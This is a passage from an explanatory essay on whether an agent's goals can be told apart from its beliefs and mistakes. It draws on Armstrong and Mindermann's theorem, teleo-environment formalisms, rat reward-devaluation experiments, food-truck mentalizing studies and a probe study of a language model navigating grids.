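3. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, the third row uses Shah's trick, whose reward function only has to run the policy.
4. Each degenerate pair therefore takes up at most n + c bits, where c is the length of the extra instructions.

c depends only on the programming language, so it stays the same however complicated the agent is. If it takes a billion bits to describe a person's behaviour, a few hundred more make hardly any difference.

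The last row doesn't depend on this construction. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds two minus signs, which cancel out and leave the behaviour unchanged. So for every sensible pair there is another of almost the same length that attributes the opposite goal.

The result depends on using a reasonable language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of bits to write. But the designer would already need to know which pair is sensible.

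Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. This might rule out the third row, where the planner runs the whole policy once for every action it considers. It would have little effect on the second row, where the planner runs the policy only once and so takes hardly any longer than the policy itself. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But an observer could get around this by dividing the possible situations into two groups and using the second row for one and the third row for the other.

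### Could the sensible split be the simplest anyway?

The proof shows that some bad explanations are short, but not that the sensible one is long. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is long, at least for people.

They argue for this partly by pointing to the number of biases that a sensible planner would need to include. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible split would have to specify how much the digits distorted each person's offer for each product, so it contains a great deal of information about mistakes. The degenerate pairs contain almost none, because they make every action perfect or every action equally bad.

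The other main argument is that people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians give systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible split would therefore also reflect the views of the person who made it.

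One referee who reviewed the paper for NeurIPS in 2018 thought that the first theorem was hardly new, given the one from 2017, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise the result about simplicity. The referee also complained that they had just assumed that the sensible pair was complex, but their reply persuaded the referee to raise the paper's score. Another referee complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour but contained no experiments on people.

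A more serious objection is that the sensible pair may be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If a person's brain applies a biased planner to a set of desires, the shortest program that behaves like that person might do the same. That program would already contain all the information about the person's biases. The degenerate pairs would have to be built from that program, so they would be slightly longer.

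The shortest description of some artificial systems seems quite likely to divide into a planner and a reward function. If a chess program looks three half-moves ahead and picks the move that seems most likely to win, the shortest description of its play is probably just that search and that goal. Such a division is less likely for people, if Carlsmith is right that their goals are partly a mess of habits, impulses and rules of thumb. The shortest description of a person might not divide this way at all, and observers could still disagree about which of its parts were desires and which were mistakes.

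But even the chess program has a reversed twin, whose goal is to lose and which picks whichever move seems least likely to achieve that. The twin might seem less probable because it needs two extra minus signs, and under the usual penalty for length, ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less probable. But its length depends on the language used to describe it, and that choice is arbitrary. As Rogers observes, maximising a reward differs from minimising a loss only by a couple of minus signs. In a language with a built-in command for minimising, the twin could be the shorter of the two.

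Further evidence can't help either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with two physical theories that make identical predictions. One may seem less likely at the start, but no observation will change their relative probability.

### Prediction and help

Critics also object that the argument would count against physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and this too allows degenerate explanations, such as a universe that started out empty and a single law that lists everything that happened afterwards. If simplicity is enough for physicists to reject such explanations, perhaps it is also enough for people who study goals.

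The usual answer is that physicists mainly want predictions, so they can use either of two theories that always predict the same things. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a similar contrast between Dennett's intentional stance, which an observer takes to predict someone, and a preference stance, which an observer takes to find out what someone wants and help them get it. All five rows of the table are equally good for predicting the wasp, but someone who wanted to help it would have to decide whether to bring it sugar or keep sugar away from it.

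This doesn't fully answer the objection, since physicists also want to know what would have happened if the universe had started differently, and they can't learn that from a law that merely lists actual events. But it does explain why the theorem isn't a problem for Dennett. An observer who only wants predictions can use the sensible row because it is easier to think with, and doesn't have to show that the others are false. Someone who uses a definition of goal-directedness to name the goal a system has is claiming more than that the row is useful for prediction.

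Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and an observer can't learn them from behaviour alone. People constantly judge each other's desires and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

The theorem therefore supports Dennett's claim that nobody can attribute goals without assuming some rationality, but the assumption can be much weaker than his. Assuming that agents usually choose actions they rate higher over actions they rate lower is enough to exclude the reversed pairs and the planner that ignores its reward function. Cherniak's minimal standard and Kokotajlo's definition would also exclude the reversed pairs.

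Assuming that a wasp is rational doesn't rule out that it wants to do exactly what it does, because a wasp with that goal would be perfectly rational. To rule this out, an observer has to assume something about goals, for example that they concern outcomes and not the agent's own movements. Neither assumption helps to decide whether a wasp that flies into a trap wants sugar or wants to be in the trap. Being in the trap is an outcome, and a wasp that wanted it would be flying there quite efficiently.

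### One area, many rectangles

If we can infer only the product of probability and utility from someone's choices, we can't work out the two separately. Similarly, if we know only that a rectangle has an area of 12 square metres, we can't tell whether it measures 3 by 4 or 2 by 6. Beliefs and goals are still different things, just as length and width are. The two farmers differ in ways that anyone can understand, even though we can't tell from their tickets.

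One way a definition of goal-directedness can go wrong is by leaving out beliefs. The maximum entropy measure, for example, scores the agent with the swapped tins by what is really in them. Because such a measure has no place for beliefs, it conflates mistakes with different goals, and more evidence about what the agent believes wouldn't improve the score.

Kosoy's definition has separate terms for an agent's beliefs and its utility function, so it can describe a wasp that wants sugar and misjudges the trap. But it accepts any pair of beliefs and utility function that scores high enough, whether or not the pair is the true one. It also adds the penalties for strange beliefs and strange goals together, giving each bit equal weight. Kosoy could instead have counted each bit of strange belief twice, and the definition would then have assigned some agents a different goal for the same behaviour.

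Someone could try to tell the farmers apart by showing them both a reliable weather forecast. If it put the chance of drought at 20 per cent, he should become less interested in the drought tickets and she shouldn't. Experiments like this can separate beliefs from goals, but only if the experimenter assumes that the information changes the agent's beliefs and not its goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer already knows how the agent would respond to every forecast, and the degenerate pairs still fit.

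Looking inside the agent may help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a full house of kings and tens and must decide whether to call or fold. Her opponent Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. The odds of this are 1 in 990 based on the cards alone, but Bob has been playing very confidently.

Alice calls. She may want the money and, judging by the cards, expect to win. Or she may be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and, judging by his confidence, expect to lose. These two goals are opposites in this hand, but each explains the call when combined with a suitable belief.

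Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is below a half. Anyone who read the code would know which Alice it described, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented that. Alice's brain has no labels, so an observer would first have to work out what its states represent.

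## A formal model that joins the goal to the believed environment

Alice's brain has no labels, but an observer can at least check whether a proposed set of labels is consistent. Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo turn this check into a definition of a rational agent in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. They assume that the observer knows exactly how the system works inside. The observer proposes a decision problem, with hidden states, actions, observations and rewards, and an interpretation map, which pairs each internal state of the system with a probability distribution over the hidden states. The system counts as a rational agent for that problem if it meets two conditions:

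1. Whenever an input moves the system to a new internal state, the belief paired with the new state is the one that Bayes' rule yields from the old belief and the input.
2. In every internal state, the system's output is the best action for the belief paired with that state.

Their example is a machine whose memory holds one number between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188, and 2 otherwise. When the number is 0, the machine outputs 1, and the number then changes to 0.25 if the next input is 1, or to about 0.67 if the next input is 2.

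An observer can read the number as the probability that a hidden switch is up. The machine then starts out certain that the switch is down. It believes that output 1 will flip a lowered switch half the time, and that input 1 has a probability of 0.2 when the switch is up and 0.6 when it is down. By Bayes' rule, after input 1 the probability that the switch is up should be

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25,

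and the same calculation for input 2 gives 0.67. The machine also meets the second condition, because Biehl and Virgo built it from a decision problem that Edward Sondik had solved in 1978.

There doesn't have to be a switch, and the machine never observes the rewards. Virgo et al. (2021) introduced the interpretation map in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* to allow for reasoners whose beliefs are consistent but wrong. An observer can even interpret a machine with no outputs as acting on a hidden state, in which case the actions exist only in the interpretation. So the definition requires the system to be perfectly efficient given its beliefs, regardless of how well it does in the real world.

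The two conditions are very strict in one way, because a system that only approximates Bayes' rule fails the first. But they are also very lenient, because any deterministic machine with a finite number of possible inputs can meet both. An observer only has to suppose that the machine believes the hidden state is an exact copy of its own memory, thinks every input is equally likely, and gets a reward of 1 for whatever output it actually produces. Knowing how a system works inside is therefore not enough to rule out Shah's trick.

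*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) replaces optimal action with regulation, which means keeping conditions within a good range, such as keeping a room between 19 and 25 °C. It proves that an observer can interpret any system that does this as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, though the beliefs may be trivial. The observer chooses both the good range and a set of conditions from which the system never leaves that range. Different choices of that set lead to different beliefs. The beliefs an observer attributes to a thermostat therefore depend partly on what the observer thinks the thermostat is for.

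### Teleo-environments

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, ignore a system's internal states and describe only its behaviour, using a transducer, which is a pair (p, t). Here p gives the probability of each output, and t takes the output that occurred and the input that followed it and returns a new transducer for the next step. For example, a thermostat might output "boiler off" with probability 1 and then, if the input is "cold", become a transducer that outputs "boiler on". A transducer contains the same information as a policy, since it fixes the probability of every output after every history.

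A teleo-environment T is a transducer for the agent's surroundings. It takes the agent's actions as inputs, and each output is a pair (s, g), where s is what the agent observes and g is either "success" or "nothing". The agent never sees g. "Nothing" means only that success has not occurred on this step, not that the agent has failed.

Let Succ(π, T) be the probability that success occurs at least once when policy π runs in T. An observer may attribute T to a system with policy π if

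Succ(π, T) ≥ Succ(π′, T) for every policy π′.

McGregor and colleagues call such an attribution permissible when the system acts exactly as a perfectly rational agent would if it believed it was in T and wanted to succeed at least once. The definition doesn't refer to the real environment.

T contains both what the agent believes and what it wants, and it may be impossible to separate the two. Suppose the two farmers each buy one ticket and never learn what the weather was. Dividing their utilities by ten turns them into probabilities of success.

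| | Drought ticket | Normal-year ticket |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Her neighbour | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 |

Each ticket leads to success with the same probability for both farmers, so they have the same teleo-environment. The observer therefore has one description to give, instead of two pairs of beliefs and utilities that fit equally well. If the farmers did see the weather afterwards, their teleo-environments would differ, because she expects droughts less often than he does. But each teleo-environment would still be permissible for either farmer's purchase.

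By contrast, inverse reinforcement learning is the usual method in AI for working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour, and it generally takes the environment as given. The observer can then state the goal separately from the environment, but will get the goal wrong if the agent is mistaken about its environment, as with the swapped tins of chocolate and liquorice. Teleo-environments avoid this error because the observer can change the believed environment along with the goal.

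In the model, successes after the first add nothing, so it can't directly represent a man who wants coffee on Monday and again on Tuesday. McGregor and colleagues mention that one could use rewards instead, and they expect the mathematics to be somewhat different, but they don't develop that version.

### Which systems have an attribution

Every system has at least one permissible attribution. The simplest is a belief that it is in what McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment, where success never occurs. All policies do equally well there, so every policy is optimal. No behaviour can therefore rule out the claim that a system believes nothing it does will help.

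An attribution like this is useless for prediction because it allows any behaviour. So McGregor and colleagues also ask when a teleo-environment specifies a policy, meaning that no other policy does as well in it. They prove that this is possible for deterministic policies and for no others.

To specify a deterministic policy, they construct an environment that tests for it. At each step, the agent receives a random observation and succeeds with probability ¾. If it ever departs from the policy, it permanently enters the doom environment, where it cannot succeed. An agent that follows the policy goes n steps without success with probability (¼)ⁿ, so it is certain to succeed eventually. An agent that departs on the first step with probability q has at least a q/4 chance of never succeeding. Later departures also carry some risk, because every sequence of observations can occur. This is Shah's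 trick again, but the peculiar part is now the agent's belief about what would happen if it acted differently.

A random policy is never the only best one. Suppose a robot turns left with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.7. Its success probability is 0.3 times that of always turning left plus 0.7 times that of always turning right. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers it averages, so one of the two fixed policies does at least as well as the robot.

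If a teleo-environment specifies a policy, an observer who knows the teleo-environment can predict exactly what the system will do. But the observer cannot infer a single teleo-environment from the policy, because many different ones can specify the same policy. For example, the wasp that flies into the trap might want sugar and overestimate its chance of escape, it might want to be in the trap, or it might believe that it is doomed unless it moves exactly as it does.

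McGregor and colleagues think this casts doubt on Orseau and colleagues' attempt to tell agents from devices by their behaviour. If every deterministic system is uniquely optimal for something, then optimal systems have no special feature for an observer to detect. This is a good objection to anyone who asks only whether a suitable goal exists. It is less damaging to Orseau and colleagues because they also consider how long the goal's description is, and a description of the testing environment is at least about as long as a description of the policy it tests for.

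### The two boxes

An observer may want to update the beliefs they attribute to an agent as it acts and makes observations. Ordinary Bayesian updating can give the wrong answer, because which beliefs fit the agent's next actions depends on its goal.

Suppose a prize is in box A with probability 0.7 and in box B with probability 0.3. The agent can open two boxes in all, one after the other. Success occurs when it opens the box with the prize, but the agent can't see whether this has happened. The prize stays where it is, so opening the right box twice would produce two successes. (In the model, the signal for an action comes one step later, so the agent also pauses for a step before its second choice.)

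Opening A twice succeeds with probability 0.7 and opening B twice with probability 0.3, but opening each box once is certain to succeed. An optimal agent that has opened A will therefore open B next.

The agent has seen nothing informative, so by ordinary updating an observer would say it still gives A a probability of 0.7. But an agent that believed this, and was just starting to look for a prize with one box left to open, would open A.

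McGregor and colleagues solve this with value-laden filtering, which also updates on the assumption that success has not yet occurred. If the agent has opened A without success, the prize must be in B. The agent behaves as if it were certain of this, although it has seen no evidence for it and the prize was probably in A.

The reason is that

Succ = (chance of success now) + (chance of no success now) × (chance of later success, given none now).

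Later actions affect only the last factor. If the agent has already succeeded, nothing it does afterwards matters, so it should plan for the case in which it has not. People do this too. Someone who may have left the oven on and cannot check will plan as if it were on, without being sure.

McGregor and colleagues also show how an observer can keep ordinary updating and change the goal instead. In the changed teleo-environment, the agent can succeed only once. It still thinks that the prize is in A with probability 0.7, but opening A again is pointless because any prize there has already counted. The table compares the three attributions after the agent has opened A.

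| Attribution | Probability that the prize is in A | Success from opening A again | Success from opening B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating, original goal | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Also updating on no success so far | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary updating, only the first success possible | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

The first row predicts the wrong box, while the other two both predict B. Those two rows give the agent opposite beliefs about whether the prize is in A, but they lead to the same prediction because they also differ in what the agent is still trying to get. This is belief-goal confounding in a case where the observer knows the whole problem the agent started with.

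The third row seems to describe a person more naturally. After opening both boxes, a person who could bet on where the prize was would surely bet on A. Opening boxes doesn't reveal this, because the goal of finding the prize gives the agent no reason to act on its belief about A a second time.

### Agents with limited memory

The proof that an observer can always update in this way combines two policies. Suppose that, after some history without success, the agent's policy were no longer the best for the updated teleo-environment. Then a policy that copied the agent up to that point and switched to a better one afterwards would have a higher overall probability of success, so the agent's policy couldn't have been the best to begin with.

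This assumes that the spliced policy is available. To represent bounded rationality, McGregor and colleagues compare an agent only with policies that have the same limits, and some limits rule out splicing. Their simplest example is a version of the absent-minded driver, a problem from game theory. A driver passes an endless row of identical exits and wants to turn off at the second. He has no memory, so he must treat every exit the same way. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, he takes the second one with probability p(1 − p), which is at most ¼, when p is ½.

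A driver who always turns off takes the first exit, and one who never turns off takes none, so neither ever succeeds. The random policy is the driver's only optimal policy. So among agents without memory, a teleo-environment can specify a system that isn't deterministic.

Updating the problem fails as well. Once he has passed the first exit, he should take the next one. Even without a memory, he could come close to this by turning off at 99 per cent of exits, but he turns off at only half. He isn't doing his best in the updated problem, so the observer can't attribute it to him, but can still attribute the original one.

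This failure can also occur without randomness. In another example from McGregor and colleagues, an agent must begin with a special move and from then on repeat the last number it saw. Its memory has exactly as many states as there are numbers, so it has no separate state for the opening. They argue informally that its best policy is to start in the state for one of the numbers, which means it makes the special move whenever it sees that number. After the opening, the updated teleo-environment requires repeating every number, which this agent never learns to do.

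The result still holds when agents are restricted to deterministic policies, because these can always be spliced if there are no other limits. But real agents have limited memory. An observer who finds one permissible attribution for such an agent, and later finds another, may find that no process of learning leads from the first to the second. This is a problem for anyone who wants attributed beliefs to resemble ordinary ones, which people are supposed to change for reasons.

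### Is it a mistake to join them?

A teleo-environment explicitly combines beliefs and goals in one description, so it doesn't separate mistaken beliefs from different goals. This does no harm to prediction, although critics fault behavioural definitions for it. An observer who has a teleo-environment that specifies a system can work out everything the system will do, including how it will respond to new information, without identifying which part of the description is belief and which is desire. For example, if the man on his way to the café reads the closing notice, that is one more observation, and the teleo-environment already determines the best action after it.

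But the observer first has to find the right teleo-environment. Nobody has watched the man in every possible situation, so people have to guess what he would do in the others. Someone who has seen him walk to the café every morning will expect him to look for coffee in a town he has never visited. They assume that he still wants coffee but has different beliefs about where to find it. A teleo-environment doesn't separate his desire from his beliefs, so the observer can't carry the desire over to the new town. The testing environment illustrates the difficulty, since it predicts a policy perfectly but nobody could write it down without already knowing the policy. People can therefore state a prediction without separating beliefs from goals, but they often arrive at one by separating them.

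Prediction seems to need something like beliefs, whether or not they are separate from goals. In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) accept that an observer can legitimately predict events by making assumptions about later ones, such as predicting a mouse's turns by assuming that it will end up at the cheese. But they argue that such explanations must include something like fallible beliefs to fit a universe in which causes act only locally. The cheese can't affect the mouse's movements directly from a distance. If an experimenter moves the cheese while the mouse is looking away, the mouse will probably go to the old spot. This counts against predicting from goals alone, but not against teleo-environments, which include where the mouse expects the cheese to be.

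The charge of conflation is fairer against a definition that uses behaviour to determine what a system wants. McGregor and colleagues allow many attributions for the same behaviour and offer no way to rank them, so their model can't be wrong about the wasp's goal, but it also can't help anyone find out what that goal is.

The model also shows that every deterministic system, including Shah's twitching robot, is perfectly efficient relative to some teleo-environment. Belief-relative efficiency is therefore informative only when something restricts which beliefs and goals we attribute to a system, such as Dennett's default of true beliefs or Kosoy's penalty for strange beliefs and complicated goals.

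## Tests that vary belief or goal, or look inside the system

In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1990) warned that an observer cannot work out an animal's beliefs and desires from a single episode and needs to see how the animal responds to a whole class of inputs.

Experimenters can change either what an agent wants or what information it has, while holding the other fixed, and see how it responds. With some artificial systems, they can also look for the belief inside the system.

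### Spoiling the reward

A rat that presses a lever for food pellets may do so because it wants a pellet and has learned that pressing produces one, or it may press out of habit. In both cases, it appears to be working efficiently for food.

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests for telling these cases apart. By their criteria, an animal's action should be explained by belief and desire only if the action responds both to changes in its effects and to changes in how much the animal values those effects. For an animal that presses a lever to get food pellets, the first test checks for the belief that pressing produces pellets, and the second checks for the desire for pellets.

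*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual form of the first test. After an animal has learned to press for a reward, the experimenter starts giving it the same reward whether or not it presses. Animals then press less, so they must have kept track of whether pressing affected their chance of getting the reward.

The second test is outcome devaluation. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats learned one action for grain pellets and another for sucrose pellets. Each rat then had an hour to eat freely from 15 grams of one food. Immediately afterwards, it could perform both actions for ten minutes, but neither produced food. Withholding food matters because a rat that got pellets during the test could learn then that it no longer liked them. In a similar experiment in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine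 Exposure*, rats pressed less for the food they had just eaten than for the other. A gap that large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments if the meal had made no difference.

Experimenters can also put an animal off a food by making the animal ill. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes experiments in which he and his colleagues did this with rats. The rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing, and learned to press about 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and at most 10 times a minute outside it. After 4, 22 or 66 training sessions, some rats received pellets together with a drug that made them sick, while a control group received the same pellets and drug on separate days. In a test without pellets, the rats that had learned to dislike the food pressed less than the controls,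 even after 66 sessions, which included roughly 1,054 rewarded presses.

The result changed in a further experiment that made the reward predictable for some animals. One group could earn a pellet in every tone and another in only half of them, but both made the same total number of rewarded presses. After the food had made them ill, the group rewarded in half the tones still pressed less, while the group rewarded in every tone kept pressing for pellets they would have refused to eat. Bouton proposes that animals pay less attention to what they are doing when the outcome is certain, which lets a habit form.

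An observer who saw only the training would have had no reason to call the first group less goal-directed. These rats pressed during the tone and got their food every time. Their behaviour became inefficient only when the food lost its value. This supports critics who say that efficiency in familiar conditions is poor evidence of a goal. But the test also relies on a standard of efficiency, because a rat counts as goal-directed if its pressing still makes sense after its desires have changed.

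### When the test fails

An experimenter may fail to change the belief or desire they meant to change. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) gives an example from Dickinson's work with G. R. Dawson. When hungry rats that have learned to work for a sugar solution become thirsty, they change how hard they work only if they have previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. The desire the experimenter is trying to change depends on this earlier learning. An experimenter who didn't know this might see no change in rats without that experience and wrongly conclude that they were acting from habit.

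Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can refute a belief attribution by itself, since one can always revise some other assumption. In their reply, Heyes and Dickinson treat their tests as useful but not conclusive.

The two sides also disagreed about chicks that kept approaching a food bowl even though this usually kept them from getting the food. Allen and Bekoff suggested that the chicks might still believe that approaching worked, because they got the food about 30 per cent of the time. If so, they would be acting efficiently given their false belief, like the man at the closed café.

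Heyes and Dickinson answered with a record of a pigeon's pecks over 40 trials. The pigeon had learned that a small light signalled food, so it pecked at the light. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever it pecked. After a while it stopped pecking, and the food came back. It then started pecking again and lost the food again. It went through this cycle twice.

If the pigeon had believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but it made the pigeon start pecking again. A false belief can explain why an animal persists in a mistake, but it is hard to think of one that an animal would adopt because the opposite behaviour had just succeeded. McGregor and colleagues' construction shows that some pair of belief and goal would still fit the pecks, as some pair does for any deterministic behaviour, but nobody would propose that pair except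 to fit the pecks.

Heyes and Dickinson accept that beliefs and desires might also cause behaviour that makes no sense in light of them, but they ask how anyone could distinguish it from behaviour that involves no beliefs. This difficulty is a good reason to use rationality as evidence of goals. It doesn't show that an animal must be rational to have goals, and Heyes and Dickinson don't need that stronger claim.

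They add that evolution can make mindless behaviour look rational in an animal's natural surroundings, so the informative tests are the ones done in unnatural surroundings. Similarly, Shah's two noughts-and-crosses programs played the same way until someone changed the rules.

### Do the rats have beliefs?

Dickinson thinks that rats pass both tests and so act on something like a belief and a desire. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher Samir Okasha agrees that some animals have such states. He argues that if inner representations cause much of what people do, they probably also cause some of what other animals do, given evolutionary continuity and similar nervous systems.

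But Okasha thinks the first test is too strict. An animal that can learn which of its actions causes which reward can probably reason along the lines of "if I did this, I would get that". An animal may be able to act on a belief and a desire without being able to reason this way. Okasha prefers a vaguer criterion, on which an animal's behaviour is goal-directed if it is so flexible and intelligent-seeming that no other explanation will do.

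A vaguer criterion may count too much behaviour as goal-directed. *Portia* spiders hunt by taking long detours around obstacles, during which they lose sight of their prey. They seem to scan the ground and plan a route before they set off. In experiments that Okasha cites, the spiders followed a simple rule about where they could see horizontal lines, and this rule leads them along the most direct route. An observer who judged the spiders by the efficiency of their paths would credit them with a plan they don't have. The rats in Bouton's experiments do something less impressive, but there is better evidence that they have a goal, because the experimenters changed the value of the outcome.

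Okasha doubts that anyone will find a fully explicit behavioural criterion, because the connection between representations and behaviour is too indirect. He also notes that if there is a difference between really having beliefs and behaving in every way as if one had them, no behavioural experiment could detect it.

### The food trucks

A rat can't report what it believes or wants, so experimenters have to change its beliefs and desires one at a time. People often seem to infer someone's beliefs and desires together from watching them walk across a car park. Chris Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues studied this inference in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017).

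In their animations, a student looks for lunch on a campus visited by Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks. The campus has only two parking places for the trucks, and a building hides one of them from where the student starts. In one animation, he can see the Korean truck but walks past it and round the building. He finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one.

Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and hoped to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appears on the screen. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at the first truck, and if he had liked Lebanese food best, he would have stayed at the second.

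Baker and colleagues' model reaches this conclusion by Bayes' rule. It assumes that the student knows what he can see from each position, updates his beliefs accordingly, and usually takes the best available step. For each combination of a belief b and a desire d, it calculates how likely the path would be, and then uses

P(b, d | path) ∝ P(path | b, d) × P(b) × P(d).

Participants rated how much the student wanted each kind of food and what he had expected to find behind the building. The model's estimates were close to their ratings, and closer for desires than for beliefs. A version in which the student already knew the location of every truck did worse, because it couldn't explain why he went to look.

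This method can establish the order of his preferences more easily than their strength. Suppose that a Korean lunch is worth 6 to him and a Mexican one 10, and that walking round the building costs 2 each way. If he stops at the Korean truck, he gets 6. If he goes to look and thinks that the Mexican truck is there with probability p, his expected utility is

8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p,

so looking is worthwhile only if p is more than 2/3. If Mexican food is worth 20 to him, looking is worthwhile as soon as p is more than 1/4. The detour therefore shows that he was fairly hopeful or very keen, but a single path can't show which.

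Even the order depends on several assumptions. The observer has to know what the student could see, because his turning back is informative only if he had just discovered something. His tastes must stay the same during the walk. He must also dislike walking, because someone out for exercise might have taken the same path. And the observer considers only three possible goals, none of which is to walk to the far end of the building and back. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't apply to an observer who assumes all this, because the assumptions exclude the degenerate explanations. They are reasonable for a student at lunchtime, but much less obviously so for an unfamiliar AI system.

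### Choosing the environment

If an agent's path has several possible explanations, the observer can watch the agent in a different environment. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead to outcomes can infer a rational agent's reward function, apart from its arbitrary scale, in surprisingly few experiments.

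A simple version shows why so few are enough. Suppose the agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, and the experimenter wants to know the value of some outcome in between. The experimenter builds an environment with two actions. One leads to the intermediate outcome for certain, and the other leads to the best outcome with probability ½ and to the worst otherwise. If the agent takes the gamble, the intermediate outcome is worth at most ½ to it, so the experimenter next tries a gamble with probability ¼. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices narrow it to about a thousandth.

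But this works only if the agent believes in the environment that the experimenter has built. Suppose an outcome is worth 0.4 to an agent that thinks its chance of winning a gamble is half the real probability. It will refuse the gamble until the real probability reaches 0.8, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the outcome is worth 0.8. Every choice the agent makes fits this value, and more gambles of the same kind would only make the estimate more precise. Arghal and colleagues note that the result also assumes the agent sees everything relevant, maximises utility perfectly, and behaves as well in new environments as in familiar ones. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

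Biologists face a similar difficulty with plankton that change their depth over the course of the day. Okasha recounts that the philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal was to keep the light around them constant, since experimenters could move them with artificial lamps. Wright thought the function of this behaviour was to keep their oxygen supply constant, while Okasha thinks it more likely helps them avoid predators. The lamp experiments show that the plankton move in response to light, even without a change in oxygen or predators. They don't show whether the plankton's goal is constant light or something else that light indicates, so the response to light could reflect either the goal or a belief about how to reach it.

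In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt assumed that an agent acts on an internal model of the world and asked how well its past behaviour can predict what it will do in an environment where no one has observed it. They proved bounds on what the agent might do there. These bounds can be wide, because agents with different world models may have behaved identically so far.

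In a hypothetical case, two delivery robots want to cross a road safely, and both cross whenever a light turns green. One believes that the green light stops the traffic, while the other believes that the light turns green once the traffic has stopped. An observer couldn't tell them apart by watching them cross. An engineer then gives each robot a button that turns the light green. The first presses it and walks into the road, while the second waits for a gap in the traffic. The observer knew that both robots were rational and wanted to cross safely, but still couldn't predict what each would do with the button.

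This makes Shah's objection to Koch more precise, because even someone who has correctly identified an agent's goal may fail to predict what it does next. A further experiment would distinguish these two robots, but someone would first have to devise it.

### Reading a language model's map

The engineer could also look for the robots' beliefs directly. An observer who can find out what an agent believes without relying on its behaviour can check whether its apparent mistakes make sense given those beliefs. Arghal and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight language model from OpenAI.

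The model had to move an agent through a grid to a goal square in as few steps as possible. At each step it received the whole grid as text, reasoned briefly, and chose up, down, left or right. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from completely open to mazes without loops. The model attempted each of the 300 grids ten times.

The researchers had also tried hiding most of the grid in fog, so that the model had to remember what it had seen. It ran into walls, and both it and a more capable model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, retraced their steps and walked towards dead ends they already knew about. The researchers couldn't tell whether such failures came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness, so they kept the whole grid visible.

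The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked its way, the model succeeded in fetching the key every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key.

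The model may have wanted the key to some extent, or it may have mistakenly believed that it needed the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which fits either explanation. They could try to separate the two, as in the rat experiments, this time by telling the model plainly that the key on this grid does nothing. If it then ignored the key, a mistaken belief would be the better explanation.

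To find out what the model believed about a grid, the researchers recorded its internal activity after it had read the grid and before it started to reason. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from this activity. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time across grid sizes, and 75.7 per cent on 11 by 11 grids. It tended to label several neighbouring squares as the goal or the agent, and often missed walls. Its best guess for the agent's or goal's position was, on average, less than two steps from the right square.

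The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on each decoded map. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The figure was 88.4 per cent on grids with few obstacles and 37.4 per cent in mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

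If this is right, the model is more like the man at the closed café than the weak chess player, at least when the grid is fairly open. The study is also one of the few attempts to measure how efficiently an agent acts given its beliefs without inferring those beliefs from the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

### How much the map explains

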